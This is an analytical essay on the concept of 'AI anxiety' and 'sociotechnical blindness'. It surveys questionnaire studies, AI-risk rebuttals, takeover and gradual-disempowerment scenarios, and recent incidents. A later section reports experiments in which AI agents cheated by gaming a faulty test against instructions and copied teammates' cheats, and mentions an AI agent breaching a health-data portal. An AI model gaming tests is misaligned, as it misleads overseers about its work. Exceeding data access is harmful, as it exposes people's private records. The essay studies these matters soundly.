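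There is good reason to think that the items used to measure sociotechnical blindness don't measure it. *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* (2026) gives "I am afraid that an AI technique/product may make us dependent" as its sample item for this factor. Johnson and Verdicchio warned about dependence themselves, so they would presumably agree with the statement, which would raise their own score for sociotechnical blindness. The item also doesn't distinguish between reasons for the fear. One person may fear dependence after thinking hard about the companies that sell AI, and another because it has never occurred to him that companies are involved, but if both are equally afraid, they get the same score.

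Other papers from 2026 use the scale but do not agree on what this factor is:

- *Artificial Intelligence Anxiety Levels Among Healthcare Professionals*, a systematic review, describes it as beliefs about people's lack of knowledge of AI applications.
- *Digital Self‐Efficacy, AI Anxiety, Academic Burnout*, a study of nursing students, describes it as an inability to comprehend AI's inner workings.
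- *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of oncology nurses, links it to misconceptions about AI's autonomy and malfunction.
- *Artificial intelligence literacy, artificial intelligence anxiety, and career optimism*, a study of music students, describes it as anxiety about perceived sociotechnical risks.

The researchers who studied nursing students would interpret a high score on the sociotechnical blindness factor as a sign of ignorance, while those who studied music students would interpret it as something closer to awareness. The two nursing papers also assign malfunction to different factors. The one on oncology nurses links it to sociotechnical blindness, while the one on nursing students assigns it to AI configuration and counts three items for sociotechnical blindness where others count four. If the description in the oncology paper reflects the wording of the items, the factor partly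 measures fear of machines acting on their own. Johnson and Verdicchio called that fear AI anxiety and used "sociotechnical blindness" to name one of its causes.

The meaning of the broader term, "AI anxiety", has also changed. Alshaibani, Al-Rahmi and Tawafak (2025), in *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale*, present a new questionnaire with the same name and abbreviation as Wang and Wang's. They developed it with 219 academics and graduate students at Taif University in Saudi Arabia, and it covers inaccurate output, accidental plagiarism, missing guidelines and the loss of research skills. One of its statements is that universities give no clear guidance on using AI tools. This is still the sort of worry Johnson and Verdicchio wanted to encourage, because it is about people failing to make a decision.

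### What the survey results can show

Unlike most users of the scale, Lemay and colleagues discuss the 2017 article directly. They fairly summarise the three mistakes it identifies, and rename the blindness factor "socio-technical illiteracy", a term they consider more neutral and descriptive. They gave the questionnaire to 65 computer science students at a US college, 57 of them men, along with questions about attitudes that encourage or discourage the use of technology. Discouraging attitudes were associated with higher scores on all four factors, while encouraging attitudes were associated with higher scores only on the renamed factor, where the effect was small (a standardised coefficient of 0.256).

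Among the 65 computer science students, the "illiteracy" score rose with enthusiasm for technology. This pattern would make more sense if the score reflected awareness of risks, though with so few students the link could easily be due to chance. Lemay and colleagues conclude that their results contradict Johnson and Verdicchio, whom they read as expecting anxiety to recede once people understood the true state of AI. But they gave out a questionnaire only once and did not test whether explaining the state of AI changed people's anxiety. Johnson and Verdicchio also did not promise that anxiety would recede, since they ended by saying that fear was justified.

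Uğur and Dursun (2025) changed the meaning again in *The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a much larger survey of 1,151 adults conducted between July and October 2024. They treat sociotechnical blindness as the sense that society is neglecting the risks of AI, and their sample item is "People often overlook the societal consequences of AI". Agreeing with this is close to the opposite of being blind. Johnson and Verdicchio would probably have given the item the highest rating, five, because it is a fair summary of their own view.

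The average score was 3.41 out of 5. People who used AI scored slightly higher than people who didn't (3.50 against 3.32), and the difference remained significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. Scores had a correlation of 0.60 with general anxiety about AI. In a regression controlling for age, gender and other factors, sociotechnical blindness was the strongest predictor of that anxiety, just ahead of suspicion about surveillance and misuse.

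The regression should be read with some caution. Willingness to learn about AI correlates positively with anxiety (0.61) but has a negative coefficient in the regression, from which Uğur and Dursun infer that openness to learning reduces anxiety. A sign can flip like this when predictors overlap heavily, but Uğur and Dursun report that their predictors hardly overlap, so the published figures are inconsistent. The simple correlation between blindness and anxiety is safer to use, although it is probably somewhat inflated because they adapted the questions for both measures from Wang and Wang's scale.

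Even taken at face value, the correlation does not support the 2017 thesis. It shows that people who think others ignore the social consequences of AI are more anxious about AI, but Johnson and Verdicchio claimed that people fear uncontrolled AI partly because they themselves fail to see the humans behind it. To test that, a researcher would have to measure this failure separately from the fear, perhaps by asking people to describe how an AI system works and counting how often they mention anyone who builds, pays for or supervises it. Better still, an experiment could give two groups the same account of an AI system, except that only one group's version mentions its makers and operators, and then ask both how likely they think the system is to get out of control.

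## Replies from AI-risk researchers and the evidence of recent systems, 2021 to 2026

Johnson and Verdicchio's longer paper had dismissed Roman Yampolskiy's imaginary machine for making people happy. Yampolskiy (2021) responded to them very briefly in *AI Risk Skepticism*, a survey of objections to the idea that AI is dangerous. He lists "sociotechnical blindness" and "AI anxiety" among many dismissive labels, alongside "technopanic", "Terminator-like fantasies" and several ruder ones, and cites *AI Anxiety* nowhere else in the paper.

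This is unfair to Johnson and Verdicchio, who supported the label with an argument and concluded that fear is justified. Yampolskiy also agrees with them more than his list suggests, because he too focuses on the people behind AI. He thinks developers should have to prove that their AI is safe. He suspects researchers and company heads of bias, because their careers and stock options depend on unobstructed development, and he compares them to the tobacco industry. He thinks the hardest argument for sceptics to answer is that somebody might build a dangerous AI on purpose.

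Yampolskiy answers two objections that appear in the 2017 papers, though he takes them from other people. One is that a machine will not protect itself unless someone programs it to. He quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who argued that humans' desire for control came from evolution and that engineers have no reason to build it into machines. LeCun added that engineers would have to be extremely talented to make a robot that would destroy everything in its path to fetch coffee, and extremely careless to leave out the obvious safeguards. Yampolskiy replies in one sentence that this dismisses research showing that such drives appear for game-theoretic and economic reasons. The research he cites is Omohundro's, so his reply offers nothing new to readers whom Omohundro did not convince. He does not answer the more interesting half of the objection, the point about careless engineers.

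He does better with the objection that an AI without a body cannot hurt anyone. He says internet access is enough because a program could act through people it hires, digital currency, connected devices or DNA synthesis. This is a good answer to Johnson and Verdicchio's question about the knife.

AI experts disagree about whether advanced AIs will develop drives of their own and whether people could always turn them off. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts, most of them academics, whether they agreed with nine statements. Field drew the statements from objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews and grouped them using Yampolskiy's categories. About half (51%) agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge spontaneously in sufficiently advanced AIs. Only 37% thought future AIs would be tools without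 goals of their own, and 35% thought people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly. When asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with different final goals will tend to share instrumental goals, 63% had either never heard of it or knew only the name. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field takes this as a reason to explain the ideas better, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Only about a tenth of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied.

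### Human frailty and checkpoints

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) is a much more careful reply to views like Johnson and Verdicchio's. Most of its seven authors are philosophers. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the open letters of 2015, so the group has some stake in the debate, although that does not affect whether its arguments are valid. They took their material from newspapers, blogs and interviews because they thought academic critics had hardly developed the case against existential risk. They do not cite *AI Anxiety*, which would have been a useful exception.

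Their "Argument from Human Frailty" begins with the premise that AI can pose an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as ignorance, recklessness or selfishness. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant frailties, which they have good reason to do anyway because the same frailties cause harm with present-day AI. People therefore have little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence and takeover.

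Swoboda and colleagues test the first premise with an example in which several groups of researchers, working separately, each do something sensible, but the results are dangerous in combination and only then. A defender could answer that failing to coordinate is also a frailty. But if a defender can always find a frailty by going back far enough, the premise is true of every harm caused by any technology and is uninformative about AI. Making it informative requires specifying which frailties matter, and that may require studying the takeover scenarios that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary. Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that people can overcome their frailties well enough, since leading experts such as Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun disagree so widely about the danger that some of them must be badly wrong.

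The charge of triviality has some force against Johnson and Verdicchio, because it is hard to think of an event that would count against their view. They hold that AI always operates in combination with people, and in their 2018 paper they trace even a superintelligence's actions back to whoever first delegated something to a machine.

A decent defence of Johnson and Verdicchio is that a truism can still be useful. Every plane crash involves human decisions, and investigators still ask which ones, because they need to know whether to change the pilots' training or the design of a valve. A truism is also worth repeating to people who keep forgetting it, and Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, give reason to think that many scholars do. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the material, institutional and economic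 conditions that AI depends on. A considerable share defined uncontrollable AI by consciousness, sentience or some other mental state, which looks a lot like the confusion about autonomy that Johnson and Verdicchio described.

This is better evidence of sociotechnical blindness than any of the questionnaires. It is limited because Bareis and colleagues ran their search in September 2024 and considered only articles in two academic databases, which excludes books such as Bostrom's. Not all AI-risk researchers make the mistake about mental states, either. Yampolskiy, for example, says the danger does not depend on whether a machine is conscious.

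Johnson and Verdicchio's position also stops being trivial if it becomes a prediction that could fail. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) make such a prediction in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society without anyone needing to think of them as a separate species. They expect AI's large economic and social effects to take decades, because methods, applications and adoption advance on different timescales. They also expect control to stay mainly with people and organisations, and controlling AI to become a growing part of people's jobs. Their prediction would fail if organisations gave up supervising AI because supervision was too slow.

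They also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they remark that contradictory worldviews can each seem tautological to those who hold them. This is a useful warning to both sides. Swoboda and colleagues come close to a tautology themselves when they discuss the "Checkpoints for Intervention Argument".

That argument resembles Johnson and Verdicchio's complaint that futuristic scenarios leave out the intermediate steps. It starts from the premise that a superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints. People would have to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, let it have weapons of mass destruction and fail to switch it off. They could intervene at each checkpoint and so prevent the disaster.

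Swoboda and colleagues see much hope only in the decision whether to build a superintelligence. Once one exists, they argue, it could probably get resources without human help and prevent a shutdown, since by definition it is far better than people at planning and persuasion. But that definition doesn't establish that it could keep a power station running. Johnson and Verdicchio dispute how far intelligence can replace workers and spare parts.

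Their doubts about the earlier checkpoint are more convincing. People would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous and then agree not to. Developers have trouble predicting what a new model will be able to do, and when the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined. Johnson and Verdicchio never said the checkpoints would work automatically, and this evidence is a serious problem for anyone who expects them to. A company's refusal to pause under commercial pressure is the kind of decision they wanted people to worry about. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice about an imaginary doomsday computer was "don't build one". In a later survey also called *AI Risk Skepticism*, Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply that this is what the field of AI safety is for, and that it calls for more resources and caution.

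### Institutions that no longer need people

Johnson and Verdicchio's stock exchange without investors is absurd because an exchange needs people. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) accept that institutions have always needed people and ask what happens if that need ends. Their scenario is almost entirely about institutions, so the charge of sociotechnical blindness does not apply to it. It does not require a secret plan, a sudden jump in ability or a coordinated attempt by machines to seize power.

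Kulveit and colleagues first explain why economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do. This is partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, going on strike or choosing what to buy. But the paper suggests it may matter more that these systems depend on people. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and for over a century roughly 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given even autocrats a reason to educate their subjects. Harmful ideologies have also been limited by their need for people, because an ideology that ruins its followers eventually has nobody left to spread it.

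If AI became a better and cheaper substitute for human work almost everywhere, firms that insisted on strict human oversight would lose business to firms that did not. Wages would shrink as a share of the economy, and consumers' influence would shrink with them. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Companies that gained from the change could spend some of the money on influencing laws and opinion, so people could not count on politics to correct the economy. People might end up rich but decide very little or, in a harsher outcome, struggle to afford land and energy because AI systems use these more profitably. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan to stop the process, and that making each AI follow its designers' intentions would not be enough.

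The argument from Kulveit and colleagues is a bigger problem for Johnson and Verdicchio than Bostrom's scenario. Johnson and Verdicchio treat human participation as a permanent feature of AI systems, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that competition could remove it. An economy might end up devoted to enormous calculations that serve no human purpose. Johnson and Verdicchio could fairly call such an economy meaningless, but that would not necessarily stop it. Anyone who tried to "follow the humans" would still find people involved in much of the process, such as the executives who cut back on oversight, but each could truthfully say that a competitor would otherwise have done it first.

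The scenario depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything, and on governments failing to redistribute income or restrain competition. Neither is certain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they also assume technological progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. That assumption needs defending, because progress depends on chip factories and power grids, which are part of the same society that is supposed to change radically.

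### Do stories of catastrophe distract people?

Johnson and Verdicchio call much AI anxiety misdirected, which suggests that it takes up attention that people could give to something better. Swoboda and colleagues call this idea the "Distraction Argument" and find little evidence for it. In 2024, for instance, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the idea in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent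 across topics. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were and how much they would matter.

The headlines about catastrophe modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The corresponding ratings for immediate harms did not fall, and they rose slightly in the first study. The only sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came in the second study, where ratings of the impact of those harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. That drop narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and it did not recur in the third and largest study. In every group of the third study, people thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

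This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim. But the participants could rate everything as worrying, whereas a parliament has limited time in session. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments don't settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulation, which is the more important question for Johnson and Verdicchio because they care most about institutions.

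### AI agents and the school at Minab

In 2017 Johnson and Verdicchio illustrated the limits on a machine's behaviour with a vacuum cleaner that will never climb walls. Recent systems provide a harder test. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments on AI agents, which are programs that plan, use tools and act with little human direction. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade cheating on the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it broke these instructions to make the faulty test pass.

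The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each working session as one agent, and most used a single OpenAI model. When that model's agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when there was no teammate's work to copy. Vaid found that the cause was a sentence in the teams' instructions telling agents that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Thirty of 68 lone agents cheated when given that sentence, while 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated without it.

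Cheating also spread between agents. Among agents who saw in the shared record that an automatic check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats reduced the spread but did not stop it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them (34%) still cheated.

The claim that programming limits behaviour still holds in one sense. Each agent had five tools and could use them at most 20 times, and seeing a teammate cheat did not give it any more tools. But Johnson and Verdicchio also thought designers could deal with a hazard by adding the right goal, such as giving Matthias's galloping robot dog the goal of avoiding obstacles. Vaid's agents had the right rule in their instructions and often broke it. A computer executes a line of code, but how reliably a trained model follows an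 instruction depends on its training, and developers do not fully control the result.

The same experiments support Johnson and Verdicchio in another way. The same model under the same rule behaved very differently in different surroundings, so a researcher who studied only the program would have missed the cause. People had chosen much of those surroundings, including the sentence about acceptance and the use of visible tests to judge the code, and they could choose better ones. Vaid suggests accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Vaid also found that copying fell from 96% to 68% when a single line reported that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

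The choice of model also mattered. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid thinks differences in training may partly explain this, but also mentions research in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents cheat in ordinary use.

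An OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, and the government learned of it only in September, according to Information Age's November report *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Limits on a machine's behaviour are little comfort if they still let it reach other people's data. The delay, however, came from how institutions behave, which supports Johnson and Verdicchio's advice to watch them.

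Human failures seem to have played a larger part in a strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's November report *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* describes how Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Press reports citing US officials attribute the deaths at the school to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI.

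Much about the case remains disputed or unknown. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to Outlook India's September article *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike.

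If the press reports are right, Minab is close to what Johnson and Verdicchio feared when they wrote that the promise of automation may tempt people into negligence, and it did not require a machine to escape human control. A human decision at the end of the process is a weak safeguard by itself. A thousand targets in 24 hours is more than one every 90 seconds, but many people may have worked in parallel, so the figure does not show how long anyone spent on each. The signatories of the 2015 weapons letter asked for "meaningful human control", and a person who approves a strike has that only with enough time and information to refuse.
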